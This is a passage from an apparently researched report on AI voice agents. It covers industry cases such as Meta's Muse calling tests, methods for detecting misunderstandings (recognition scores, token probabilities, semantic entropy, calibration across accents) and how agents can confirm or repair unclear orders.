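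The job cuts are hard to justify even on the bank's own figure. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls for each of the 45 jobs, or roughly nine per working day. That would not free up 45 people unless the calls were very long or the bank was counting on further savings. The mistake may have been more in the staffing plan than in the bot. The case is therefore good evidence against cutting staff because of an early fall in calls, but little can be inferred from it about how well the bot understood callers.

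Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 puts AI voice bot on broadband support calls* describes a narrower trial by Virgin Media O2, a British telecoms company. The agent handles routine broadband faults, and customers who need more help can still speak to an employee. The narrow scope should make it easier to recognise calls the agent cannot handle. In September 2026 the company was still monitoring the agent's performance, so it is too early to tell whether the approach works.

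### Agents that call businesses

In all these cases, a customer called a business and reached its voice agent. Some agents now call businesses on a user's behalf. For example, when a user asks for a haircut on Friday, the agent phones the salon to book it.

Susskind knew that the agent had his order wrong because he knew what he wanted. But when an agent calls a salon for a user, an employee who hears a request for Thursday can't know that the user asked for Friday, and the user isn't on the line to correct it. Only the agent knows both what the user asked for and what the salon was told, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the user arrives on the wrong day. If the salon also uses a voice agent, no person hears the conversation.

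The person who answers also never chose to deal with an agent. A busy salon employee has much less reason to repeat an answer several times than a patient who needs an appointment, and can hang up.

Google tried to deal with such problems in Duplex, an agent it presented in 2018 that phoned businesses to make reservations. Google said the agent monitored itself and passed tasks it could not complete to a human operator. The New York Times reported in 2019 that people were making about a quarter of the calls. That figure does not measure how well the self-monitoring worked, because the agent cannot detect its own confusion on a call that a person places from the start.

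### Why Meta tried human callers

Meta repeated the experiment with Muse, its personal AI agent, in September 2026. Shortly after launching a feature that phones US businesses, it told employees that Muse could pass requests to a "trained human agent" who would place the call. The test covered half of Meta's employees. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, and Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, describe internal posts about it.

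One reason for the test was that businesses refused to talk to the agent. An employee complained that an insurance company kept hanging up when it learned the caller was an AI. A Meta vice president wrote that human callers could raise the success rate to 95–98% in some tests, compared with a "lower percentage" for the AI.

She gave no figure for the AI, so the size of the gap is unknown. The gap would also be a poor measure of confusion, because a human caller could avoid hang-ups as well as misunderstandings. Suppose that out of 100 calls, businesses hang up on 20 and the agent misunderstands five. The agent succeeds 75 times, and with perfect understanding it would succeed only 80 times. Meta would need to count hang-ups separately to learn how often Muse misunderstood anyone.

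The agent can complete some difficult calls. Koebler quotes a Meta AI researcher who said that Muse had worked through a phone menu, waited on hold and resolved a problem with a customer-service representative. The researcher was praising an employer's product, but the call described was longer than a typical table reservation.

The test went wrong mainly because Meta did not tell users about the human callers. One tester had shared information assuming an AI would make the call, and found out only afterward. Another employee said a transcript showed the contractor making a racist reference. The vice president called it "a miss" to start the test without proper disclosures and said Meta had rolled it back. A Meta spokesperson said the employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that Meta would release the feature only with proper disclosures.

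The same complaint could have been made about M, an assistant that Meta tested about ten years earlier. Media reports later estimated that human operators had carried out around 70% of its tasks. Privacy is a more pressing problem on the phone, because a call to a doctor or an insurer can involve sensitive details. A company that wants to use human operators should therefore ask the user before the call, when they can still decide what to share.

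By mid-November, Meta was offering Muse's calls to US businesses to paying subscribers, according to Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*.

### Handing off to an operator or back to the user

Several smaller companies openly combine agents with people. In a marketing example from Duckbill's *The Human API*, an agent rebooking a flight finds that the airline requires a phone call. The agent passes the task to a Duckbill worker, who calls the airline and gets the change fee waived. This handoff is fairly easy to trigger because the agent has run into a known limit and does not need to detect a misunderstanding.

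Dazzle AI, a start-up run by former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer, reports a harder case. A user who was having a roof replaced and a window repaired also wanted to buy a glass tabletop. The agent confused the two kinds of glass and tried to work out whether the tabletop would fit in the window. Dazzle's software flagged the task and a person sorted it out within seconds, according to Сизов (2026), *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів*, a Ukrainian account of a CNBC report. This was not a phone call, and the story comes from the company, but it is a rare example of software detecting a misunderstanding and handing the task to a person.

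Sometimes the agent should ask the user instead of an operator. Suppose a user wants a table for four at 7 p.m., and the restaurant can offer either 8:30 or an outdoor table at 7. Even if the agent heard every word, neither it nor an operator knows which the user would prefer, so it has to ask the user. But if the agent cannot make out the employee's voice over the kitchen noise, an operator can take over immediately, and contacting the user would only waste time.

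A restaurant employee may not have time to wait while the agent checks with the user. The agent can keep the employee on the line while it messages the user, or it can hang up and call back later, when the table may be gone. A company can reduce the problem by settling more details before the call.

In a 2026 press release, *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone*, the Singapore company AI Rudder promises that its calling service will call only after the user approves the plan, and will report back with proof of what the two sides agreed. Approving the plan should catch a wrong date, but it won't help with an unexpected offer unless the plan includes a second choice, such as any indoor table before 9 p.m.

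Approval also won't prevent mistakes in the conversation itself. AI Rudder's chief executive gives the invented example of a restaurant employee who begins to suggest a time on Tuesday and pauses to check. The agent cuts in to accept before the employee has given a time. A similar error occurred in the freight negotiations described earlier, where two agents treated a stray "ok" as agreement to a price. Proof after the call would let the user discover such a mistake, but only after the agent had made the commitment.

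Grok Bot, a competing personal agent, provides live transcripts of its calls. A user who watches the transcript could notice a mistake earlier, but people delegate calls largely so that they don't have to follow them. The transcript can also contain the same recognition error that misled the agent. Grok Bot's terms still make users legally responsible for the calls, including compliance with recording and robocall laws, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). Users therefore have good reason to want an agent that checks with them before agreeing to anything they have not approved.

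## How an agent can tell that it has misunderstood

An agent can detect a misunderstanding from speech recognition scores, the language model's probabilities, outside records such as a menu, and the caller's reaction. Each of these signals misses some errors, and some signals are available only after the agent has replied.

### Scores from speech recognition

A speech recogniser writes its transcript in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The probability of the token it chooses can serve as a confidence score, and averaging these scores over a word's tokens gives a score for the word. The scores are ready as soon as the transcript is, so using them adds almost no delay.

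Speech recognisers' confidence scores are only moderately good at detecting errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, ran nine recognisers on 90 English recordings and flagged every word that scored below a threshold. Depending on the recogniser, only 41–55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught 36–64% of the wrong words. A live agent would probably do worse, because the researchers picked the best threshold for each recording afterwards. That threshold averaged 0.55 for one recogniser and 0.94 for another, so a developer who switches recognisers has to set it again.

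A word that the recogniser leaves out has no score. If the recogniser drops "one" from "one pizza, half pepperoni and half cheese", every remaining word can still score highly.

In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used small detectors that read the speech recogniser's internal activity. One looks for speech that the recogniser left out of its transcript. It found about 45% of the omitted words in artificially distorted recordings of financial calls. It did best when parts of the audio were missing (63%) and worst with echo and noise (20%).

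Two other detectors separate words that were unclear in the audio from words that were clear but unknown to the recogniser, such as an unusual surname. This matters because repeating an unknown name rarely helps. On clean recordings of financial speech, the detector for unknown words found 58% of the wrong words, compared with 24% for an ordinary confidence score at the same false-alarm rate. On accented speech it found 39%, compared with 13%, but still missed most of them. The detectors also did worse than the ordinary score on one of the four collections they were not trained on.

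### Probabilities from the language model

Recognition scores cover only the words. To measure how strongly the language model favours an interpretation, a developer can use the probability it assigns to each token it writes. For example, the developer can have the model choose between A, one pizza, and B, two pizzas. The probability of the token "A" then measures how strongly the model favours one pizza.

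Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, tested this signal on four openly available models that take in sound directly, using multiple-choice questions about recordings. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50%, and the probability of the first token gave 74%, which is useful but far from reliable. This probability suits a live conversation because it requires no extra call to the model and is available before the agent speaks.

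An agent's uncertainty is harder to measure in a spoken reply than in a multiple-choice letter. If the reply to a pizza order begins with "Sure", uncertainty about that first token is little help in judging whether the agent has the right number of pizzas. When Grace and Wang removed the answer choices, the models' average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. They could still compare answers by their most uncertain token, and that token was more uncertain in the wrong answer than in the right one 69% of the time. The agent has to write its whole reply to find that token, but it can do so before reading the reply aloud. For an order, a developer could also check how uncertain the model was about the token that fills the quantity field in the tool call.

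### Agreement among several interpretations

The agent can also generate several interpretations with some randomness and compare their meanings. If six out of ten attempts at the pizza order give one pizza and four give two, the agent has no firm interpretation.

Semantic entropy is a common measure of this disagreement. It groups answers with the same meaning and computes −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. The result is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.67 for a split of six to four, and 0.69 for an even split between two meanings. "One half-and-half pizza" and "a pizza with two halves" count as the same answer, so differences in wording do not raise the score.

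Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, drew ten samples per question from three audio models. On one general test, semantic entropy rated wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones 82–84% of the time, compared with 62–72% for a measure based on the probability of the whole answer. The methods ranked less consistently when the recording did not contain the answer, which is a concern for voice agents because callers often leave out something the agent needs.

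Grace and Wang found the opposite order, with ten samples giving 71% and the first token 74%. The results probably differ because Kuan and colleagues used the probability of the whole answer, which an unusual choice of words can lower even when the answer is correct, while Grace and Wang used the probability of the one token that decided the answer.

Generating ten answers at once takes little longer than generating one, but it costs several times as much. Comparing the answers also doesn't reveal an error that all ten share. For example, if speech recognition has dropped the word "one", all ten may wrongly list two pizzas.

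Kuan and colleagues also used the uncertainty score to decide when a model should reason for longer, which saved 36–76% of the tokens that constant reasoning would have used. But on one test longer reasoning made all three models less accurate. Using it only on uncertain questions did not help either, so detecting uncertainty correctly is of little use if the agent responds in a way that lowers accuracy.

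### Confidence that the model states

A developer can ask the model how sure it is, even when the supplier does not reveal any probabilities, but the confidence it states is often far too high. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), GPT-4o answered 76% of questions about tables correctly while stating an average confidence of 99.5%. Its stated confidence was also almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

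Gemini 2.5 Flash was overconfident too, with 89% stated confidence and 66% accuracy. However, its wrong answers had lower stated confidence than its right ones about 81% of the time. A developer could correct for this overconfidence by setting a higher threshold, but no threshold would make GPT-4o's scores useful.

Newer models still have this problem. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated. Several did worse than a random baseline, despite reasonable accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on the same questions. Stated confidence was 60–78 points above accuracy and 25–60 points above the token probabilities. Token probabilities are usually the better choice if a developer has access to them,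 and using them avoids the extra call.

### What is lost without a transcript

In a cascade, a developer can get scores from both the recogniser and the language model. A speech-to-speech model does not need a transcript, so it may not produce word scores.

OpenAI's *Client Secrets*, a reference page for developers, explains that a separate model writes the transcript if the developer requests one. The transcript is only guidance, because it may differ from the voice model's interpretation of the audio. Developers can get token probabilities for the transcript, but these measure the transcription model's uncertainty, not the voice model's. The transcript can also arrive after the voice model has begun to reply.

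OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example in which the transcript reads "I had otoo accident" but the voice model correctly understands "auto accident". A low confidence score for "otoo" would have been a false alarm. The model can also reply wrongly when the transcript is correct and its confidence score is high.

A developer can still check the voice model against the transcript. If the transcript contains "one pizza" and the tool call lists two, at least one model has made a mistake. Alternatively, OpenAI's guide suggests asking the voice model itself for a transcript outside the conversation. In the guide's examples, this costs 3–5 times as much as ordinary transcription, or 16–22 times as much with the whole conversation included. This transcript should match the voice model's interpretation more closely, so it is less likely to expose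 the model's mistakes.

A voice model's text probabilities may contain a useful signal, but outsiders cannot see them. Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, played monologues to five families of full-duplex models. In the two whose probabilities they examined, Moshi and PersonaPlex, the text probabilities fell after the speaker said something false. Yet the models were far more likely to speak after a direct address or a silence than after a false statement or a hazard. A developer with access to the probabilities could have the agent ask a question when they drop.

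### Checks against the menu, account or calendar

An agent can check what it heard against outside records, which do not depend on the model's confidence. The menu lists what the restaurant sells, the calendar shows whether a Thursday slot exists, and the account may show that the caller has no policy with the number the agent wrote down.

The simplest checks take almost no time. In OpenAI's example insurance agent, policy numbers have two groups of four letters or digits. If the transcript contains only seven characters, one is missing, even if the recogniser's confidence score was high. A wrong digit would pass this check. Looking up the number would catch the error unless the wrong number belongs to another customer, but a lookup takes longer. Tool calls added about a second in the freight negotiations described earlier.

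Checks against records such as a menu or calendar catch impossible interpretations but not plausible wrong ones. An agent that confuses two pizzas won't detect the mistake if both are on the menu, and it won't notice that it misheard Thursday as Friday if both days are free. It can flag unusual orders, such as nine sweet teas, but some customers do want nine. Checks also fail when the records are out of date, for example if the kitchen has run out of an item that the software still lists.

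### What the caller does

When a caller corrects the agent or repeats a request, this can reveal a plausible mistake that checking against records would miss. Software can detect many of these corrections and repetitions by comparing each turn with the previous ones. But they come at least one turn after the mistake, and only if the agent has said enough for the caller to notice it.

Silence is more ambiguous, because the caller may be confused by the question, looking for a credit card or talking to someone else. OpenAI's interface lets developers set a timer of 5 to 30 seconds, after which the agent speaks again. That delay is long enough to avoid interrupting most pauses but too long to prevent an error.

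A raised voice can mean that the caller is frustrated or on a noisy street. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) reports that recognition confidence varies with the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance. Recognition errors can also cause more errors, because a caller who has to repeat something may pronounce it with exaggerated care, and the recogniser may get this unusual speech wrong again.

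A request for a person is the clearest signal that the caller wants a handoff, but it does not show that the agent misunderstood anything. Some callers ask before the agent has had a chance to make a mistake.

### Combining the signals

A weak signal can become useful when combined with others. In an early demonstration, *Learning to Predict Problematic Situations in a Spoken Dialogue System* (2000), Walker, Langkilde and colleagues trained a program to predict which calls would go wrong. They used 4,774 calls from real customers to AT&T's "How May I Help You", a phone system that let callers describe their request in their own words.

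The system sorted requests into 14 tasks, such as placing a call or getting credit for a wrong number, plus a category for everything else. A human agent monitored each call and could take over. The researchers counted a call as problematic if the caller hung up, the human took over, or the system completed the wrong task. About 36% of the calls were problematic, so a predictor that always forecast success would have been right 64% of the time.

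The program learned if-then rules from information the system had recorded, including the recognised words, the length of each utterance, the confidence in each task and the number of repeated questions. The researchers also tried adding information that people had labelled by hand, to estimate how much better the predictor could get:

| What the predictor had seen | Accuracy with automatic information | Accuracy with human labels added |
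|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always predict success) | 64.0% | – |
| First exchange | 72.3% | 77.0% |
| First two exchanges | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| Whole call | 87.0% | 92.3% |

Only a prediction made from the first two exchanges leaves time to act on it. The whole-call figure measures how well the program can recognise a failed call after it has ended.

One rule predicted trouble if the system was only modestly more confident in its first choice of task than in its second and the caller had spoken for more than about seven seconds. Another predicted trouble if confidence was moderate or low and the caller had pressed keys on the phone. A long answer or a key press is weak evidence alone, but either one adds to the concern when the system's interpretation is already doubtful.

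The predictor's accuracy overstates how well it would work for callers. The predictor was also tested on how many problematic calls it caught after two exchanges, using only information that did not depend on AT&T's particular tasks. At the reported rates, about 359 out of 1,000 calls would go wrong. The predictor would catch 192 of them, miss 167, and raise 55 false alarms.

The misses matter because some failed calls appear to go smoothly. In one, the caller wanted to know the amount of a bill, but the system interpreted this as a request to bill a call to another number. It asked for the numbers it needed, the caller gave them, and it placed a call the caller had not requested.

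Adding one human label, whether the system had understood each utterance, raised the accuracy of the same general predictor after two exchanges from 78.6% to 86.5%. All the other human labels together added almost nothing. The system could not directly observe this label, the most useful one for predicting trouble, but software could estimate it correctly about 85% of the time.

In a follow-up, *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System*, Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues proposed using such a predictor to decide when to transfer a call to a person. The predictor's fully automatic version beat the baseline by 13.2% after two exchanges.

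The exact rules would not transfer to a modern agent, which handles more kinds of requests and rarely reports that it has no interpretation. The training labels were also imperfect, since a caller might hang up for an unrelated reason, such as a crying child. But the method still applies. A restaurant could train a predictor on calls that ended in corrected orders or refunds, using current signals such as token probabilities and disagreement between the transcript and the tool call.

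Research on language models often treats the problem as detecting dialogue breakdown. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) defines breakdown as a loss of coherence, relevance or fluidity, and aims to detect it after every reply. This should help with an agent that contradicts itself or keeps adding chicken nuggets after the customer says stop. It is less promising for the pizza order, where every reply was coherent and relevant. To catch that mistake, a detector would need to compare the order with what the caller asked for.

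### Why fluent models miss their own errors

Speech recognisers learn which sounds match which words and which words tend to follow each other. Learning these word patterns helps them transcribe unclear speech, but it also lets them produce fluent sentences that nobody said.

In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. The speakers were people with and without aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority. Invented text was more common for speakers with long pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

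Recordings without speech cause far more trouble. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on various sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of them, often repeated acknowledgements or phrases typical of subtitles. An invented acknowledgement is especially dangerous in a voice agent. If the agent asks whether to place an order and the recogniser turns a cough into "okay", the agent may treat it as consent.

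Newer recognisers also write text when they hear only noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of noise recordings, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. A model trained to account for uncertainty in the sound wrote text for only 4.5%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues found signs of invented text in Whisper's internal activity. By adjusting that activity, they cut the rate of invented text for large-v3 from 87% to 27% on their own set of sounds, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. The rates vary widely because the sounds differ. Both fixes suggest that the audio already contains the information needed to avoid many inventions.

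Developers can also run a separate speech detector first and discard any text transcribed while nobody is talking. Filtering out phrases the transcriber often invents helps too, although a filter that removed "okay" would also delete real answers.

Confidence scores often miss invented text because they partly measure how predictable a sentence is. In one recording of a speaker with an Indian accent, "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" was transcribed as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The wrong version is a much more ordinary sentence, so a recogniser could easily give it a high score.

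To test what happens when a model has less evidence, Grace and Wang removed the audio but kept the question and the answer choices. Average accuracy fell by 17.8 points, and the models became somewhat more uncertain. But their uncertainty scores also became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, by about 10 points on average.

Heavy noise has a similar effect. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) found that Whisper's confidence scores stayed fairly reliable until the noise was about three to ten times as powerful as the speech. Beyond that, 10–20% of its tokens were wrong but had scores above 0.7. An agent with a threshold of 0.7 would have accepted all of these errors.

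### Who gets misunderstood more often

Average error rates hide large differences between callers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on about 43,000 recordings. In one collection, people in the United States read the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary could not explain the results. Black speakers had the highest word error rate with every recogniser. The most accurate recogniser, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of Black speakers' words wrong, compared with 2.8% for white speakers.

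In the other collection, Indian and African accents were the hardest for every recogniser. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0% on Indian-accented English, compared with 13.2% for a smaller Whisper model. About half of large-v3's errors were words that nobody had said. It inserted nearly ten words for every 100 spoken, compared with about one for US accents. The five recognisers built around large language models inserted no more than about three per 100.

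Pauses can widen the gap. When the researchers inserted silence into the recordings, the smallest Whisper model's error rate rose fourfold on African accents but barely changed on Canadian ones. These tests used separate recognisers, and speech-to-speech models may have different gaps. Even so, a company should not assume that an agent with good average accuracy will understand callers with accents or speech impairments, such as the stroke patient who could not get past her surgery's agent.

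A single confidence threshold can make this inequality worse. If the scores stay high when the agent misunderstands an unfamiliar accent, the agent will get more of those callers' orders wrong without asking them more questions. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes this pattern in software that verifies a speaker's identity. For underrepresented accents, the software could still tell speakers apart, but its scores became much less trustworthy.

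### Correcting the scores with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfident scores. A model gives each option a raw score, then converts the raw scores into probabilities. Suppose it gives "one pizza" a raw score of 4 and "two pizzas" a raw score of 1. The probability of "one pizza" is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or 95%.

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, the temperature, before this conversion. With a temperature of 2, the raw scores become 2 and 0.5, and the probability of one pizza falls to 82%. One pizza still ranks first, because dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the options. Developers choose the temperature using past calls for which they know the right answer. If orders with a probability of 95% turned out right only 82% of the time, a temperature of 2 would correct the probability.

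That correction can be right on average but wrong for each group of callers. Suppose half of these orders came from callers with familiar accents, and the agent got 95% of them right. The other half came from callers with unfamiliar accents, and it got 69% right. The average is 82%, so a temperature of 2 looks right. But the new score is too low for the first group and too high for the second, which would need a temperature of about 3.75.

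If the agent confirms only orders that score below 80%, it will accept every order in this example without confirming it, including the 31 wrong ones in every 100 from the second group. Raising the threshold to 85% would make it confirm every order from both groups. A developer can find this problem only by comparing scores with results for each group separately.

Using a different temperature for each group is harder, because the agent would have to guess a caller's accent or disability. Huo and colleagues avoid this by predicting which tokens are likely to be overconfident and lowering only those scores. In heavy noise, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.6 to 3.6 points, but the scores were hardly any better at separating right tokens from wrong ones. They tested the method on noise, not accents, so it would still need to be checked for each group.

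A single temperature also cannot correct every score that is too low. Many recognisers compare whole sentences, so the best sentence may contain a word that was only the second choice at its step. That word's score cannot exceed 50% at any temperature, even if the rest of the sentence makes it almost certain. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, trained a tiny program that also considers a word's rank and the scores of the words around it. On clean audiobook recordings, it reduced the average gap for words from 1.67 to 0.35 points and added less than 0.1 milliseconds per utterance, so it would be fast enough for a live call.

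Even perfectly calibrated scores would not treat all callers equally. Suppose the agent confirms every order that scores below 80%, and each group places 100 orders:

| | Familiar accents | Unfamiliar accents |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a score of 95% | 80 (4 wrong) | 40 (2 wrong) |
| Orders with a score of 60% | 20 (8 wrong) | 60 (24 wrong) |
| Correct orders that the agent confirms anyway | 12 of 88 (14%) | 36 of 74 (49%) |
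| Wrong orders that the agent accepts | 4 of 12 (33%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |

The scores are accurate for both groups, but callers with unfamiliar accents have to confirm about half of their correct orders. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* cites a mathematical result that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when the agent is right more often for one group than for another. In that case, no imperfect score can be calibrated within each group and also produce equal error rates at every threshold. Extra questions are usually better than wrong orders, but avoiding both would require better recognition of these callers' speech.

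## How an agent should admit confusion and try to repair it

An agent that suspects a misunderstanding can check with the customer in several ways. Some take longer than others, and they expose different mistakes.

### Seven ways to check an order

Suppose a drive-thru customer asks for a cheeseburger combo with chili instead of fries, and a lemonade. The times below are rough estimates that assume people and agents speak two and a half words a second. They include the customer's answer but not the pauses between turns.

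| Form | What the agent says | Seconds | Mistakes it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Sorry?" | 5 | None directly, because the customer can't tell what the agent heard |
| Request for the missing part | "What would you like instead of fries?" | 3 | The customer did not want a replacement |
| Offered reading | "Chili instead of fries?" | 2 | Wrong side, or chili as an extra |
| Choice of two | "Chili instead of fries, or as well as fries?" | 4 | Whichever of the two readings is wrong |
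| Explicit confirmation | "You want chili instead of fries. Is that right?" | 4 | Same as the offered reading |
| Implicit confirmation | "Chili instead of fries. Anything else?" | 2 | Same, but only if the customer speaks up |
| Full read-back | "That's one cheeseburger combo with chili instead of fries, and one lemonade. Is that right?" | 6 | Any wrong, missing or extra item |

"Sorry?" is short, but the customer has to repeat the whole order. A specific question is usually faster overall, and the customer learns which part the agent understood. If the agent asks the customer to confirm a guess, a distracted customer may say "yes" to a wrong one. Offering two guesses reduces this risk because "yes" doesn't answer the question, but it only helps if one of them is right.

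The pizza agent at the start of this report used implicit confirmation when it named two pizzas and went straight on to the delivery address. This form adds the least time because it needs no separate answer. The agents in the freight negotiations typically took two to three seconds to reply, so any form that needs its own answer adds at least that much more time. But with implicit confirmation, the customer has to notice the mistake while thinking about the next question.

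Only a full read-back of the order can reveal an item that the agent dropped without noticing. The agent should read the order from the ordering system's record, because if it reads from its own memory of the conversation, the customer will hear a correct order even when the tool call has failed.

Under the scoring rules that Bogavelli and colleagues use for voice agents, an agent should clear up doubts about codes, names and values before it changes a record or does something irreversible. It does not need to ask before a simple lookup unless the lookup fails. This is sensible because checking everything would take too long, and an agent can usually repeat a lookup but may not be able to undo a flight cancellation.

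### Matching the response to the problem

The best question depends on what went wrong. Peng and colleagues, whose error detectors the previous section described, built a system that chooses its question based on the likely cause of the error. If the sound was unclear, it asks the speaker to repeat the words or find a quieter place. If the sound was clear but the word was unfamiliar, it asks for a spelling or an explanation. When both detectors flag the same word, the system treats it as unfamiliar.

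Asking speakers up to three rounds of questions reduced the word error rate from 17.6% to 12.1% on noisy recordings of financial calls, and from 6.1% to 4.7% on Indian-accented English. These results are probably optimistic, because a language model played the speakers and a clean synthetic voice read out their answers. When the answers kept the original speaker's accent, the error rate on Indian-accented English fell only to 5.2%, so about a third of the improvement there came from the clean voice. On clear recordings of people reading aloud, asking questions worked no better than having a language model correct the transcript by itself.

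The system often got the cause wrong, but recordings with a wrong diagnosis still showed about 60% of the improvement. The larger loss came from errors the detectors never flagged. This suggests that noticing trouble and asking about the right word matter more than identifying the exact cause.

Sometimes the agent should say nothing. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, examined what people had said when a smartwatch assistant in German-speaking countries failed to find a likely interpretation. Most of the users were between 60 and 90 years old. After removing duplicates, the researchers sorted 3,030 utterances by hand:

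| What the assistant had picked up | Share | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or noise not meant for it | 70.6% | Stay silent |
| A clear request that it could carry out | 24.1% | Interpret the request again |
| A clear request for something it could not do | 3.4% | Explain the limit |
| An unclear request, or several at once | 1.9% | Ask which one the user means |

A generic "Sorry, I didn't understand" suits almost none of these cases. The shares would be different on a phone line, where the caller has dialled a number to talk. But a drive-thru microphone also picks up passengers and other cars, and an agent that asked for a repeat each time would be a nuisance. A small classifier separated speech meant for the assistant from everything else with about 91% accuracy. It was faster and more accurate than the language models in the test, though those models were small.

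### Why asking again often fails

Bohus and Rudnicky compared ten responses to a non-understanding in their room-booking system. For about half of the 46 callers, the system chose a response at random each time, which makes the comparison fair. The researchers counted a recovery if the system correctly understood what the caller said next.

| What the system did | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Moved on to a different question | 64.4% |
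| Explained its progress and what the caller could say | 58.5% |
| Briefly told the caller what to say | 56.5% |
| Repeated its own question | 49.2% |
| Explained the question and told the caller what to say | 48.6% |
| Asked the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Apologised and asked a longer version of the question | 37.7% |
| Only said that it might not have understood | 35.7% |
| Asked the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
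| Stayed silent | 31.2% |

The system used each response only 46 to 90 times, so small differences mean little. The top three did not differ reliably from one another, and neither did the bottom four.

Asking the caller to repeat failed two times out of three, probably because the cause of the first failure, such as a strong accent or an unknown word, was usually still there. Over-pronouncing the words the second time can make recognition worse. Skantze's *Exploring non-understanding recovery* gives an example in which a speaker said "that's right", was asked to repeat it, and said it again. The recogniser had not learned the phrase and produced nonsense both times.

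Asking the caller to repeat works better when the cause of the problem has passed, such as a slammed door. For the other callers in the room-booking study, a person listened in and had one or two seconds to pick the system's response. With a person choosing, requests to repeat succeeded 53.0% of the time. Non-native speakers completed 57.4% of their tasks this way, compared with 31.6% when the system chose at random. Native speakers completed 85.2% either way.

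Software at the time would not have matched this result, because the person could hear the callers and the system could not make sense of them. A modern agent has more tools, including error detectors and models that process the sound directly. At the very least, it can avoid making the same request twice in a row. If "Sorry?" fails, the agent can say what it thinks the caller meant or offer two possibilities to choose from.

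### Should the agent admit it or move on?

Moving on did best in the room-booking study, and people tend to do it without being told to. In an experiment, Skantze paired 16 Swedish speakers. One person in each pair walked around a simulated campus on a screen while the other gave directions. The guide could not hear the walker and saw only a speech recogniser's transcript, which got about 42% of the words wrong.

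When guides could not understand the text, they said so only about a third of the time. In another third of cases they gave the next direction, and in the rest they asked about the walker's surroundings. One guide asked whether the walker could see a wooden house, got an unintelligible answer, and then asked about a restaurant sign that would confirm the same location. Questions like this led to significantly fewer non-understandings on the next turn, but admitting the problem or giving another direction did not.

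The walkers also rated their success lower when the task took longer and when the guide more often admitted not understanding. How often the guide failed to understand made no measurable difference by itself. Eight pairs is limited evidence, but it gives designers a reason to have agents ask a useful question instead of apologising.

The drawback is that the walkers wrongly believed their guides had almost always understood them. This did little harm on the campus, because a walker who saw no restaurant sign would say so, and the guide would learn that the guess was wrong. A customer placing an order may have no such chance to reveal a misunderstanding. If a customer mentions a peanut allergy, and the agent catches only the word "peanut" and asks about drinks next, the customer will reasonably assume that the kitchen knows about the allergy.

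The recovery rates in the room-booking study do not measure this problem. When the system could not understand whether a caller wanted a small or a large room, it could move on by suggesting a specific room. Understanding the caller's reply to that suggestion counted as a recovery, even though the system had never learned what size the caller wanted. This did little harm because the caller could still reject the room, whereas no later question would have brought up the allergy.

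An agent can therefore skip the admission if its next question recovers the missing information or reveals its guess. If it missed the size of a lemonade, "What size lemonade?" is enough. But if the customer would otherwise believe that the agent had recorded something it missed, the agent should admit that it missed it. Skantze also cites experiments in which people asked for clarification much more often when dictating to each other than when solving a problem together, even with the same amount of noise. Taking down an address or the name of a medicine is closer to dictation.

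The agent can also admit confusion and then move the conversation forward. In Bohus and Rudnicky's example of the most successful response, the system said "Sorry, I didn't catch that" before it moved on and suggested a room. Responses that only admitted a problem, or only asked for a repetition, did badly because they gave the caller nothing new to work with. Apologizing may still make a response less effective, since the plain repeated question did better than a longer version with an apology. But the extra length could also explain the difference.

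### Language models ask too little

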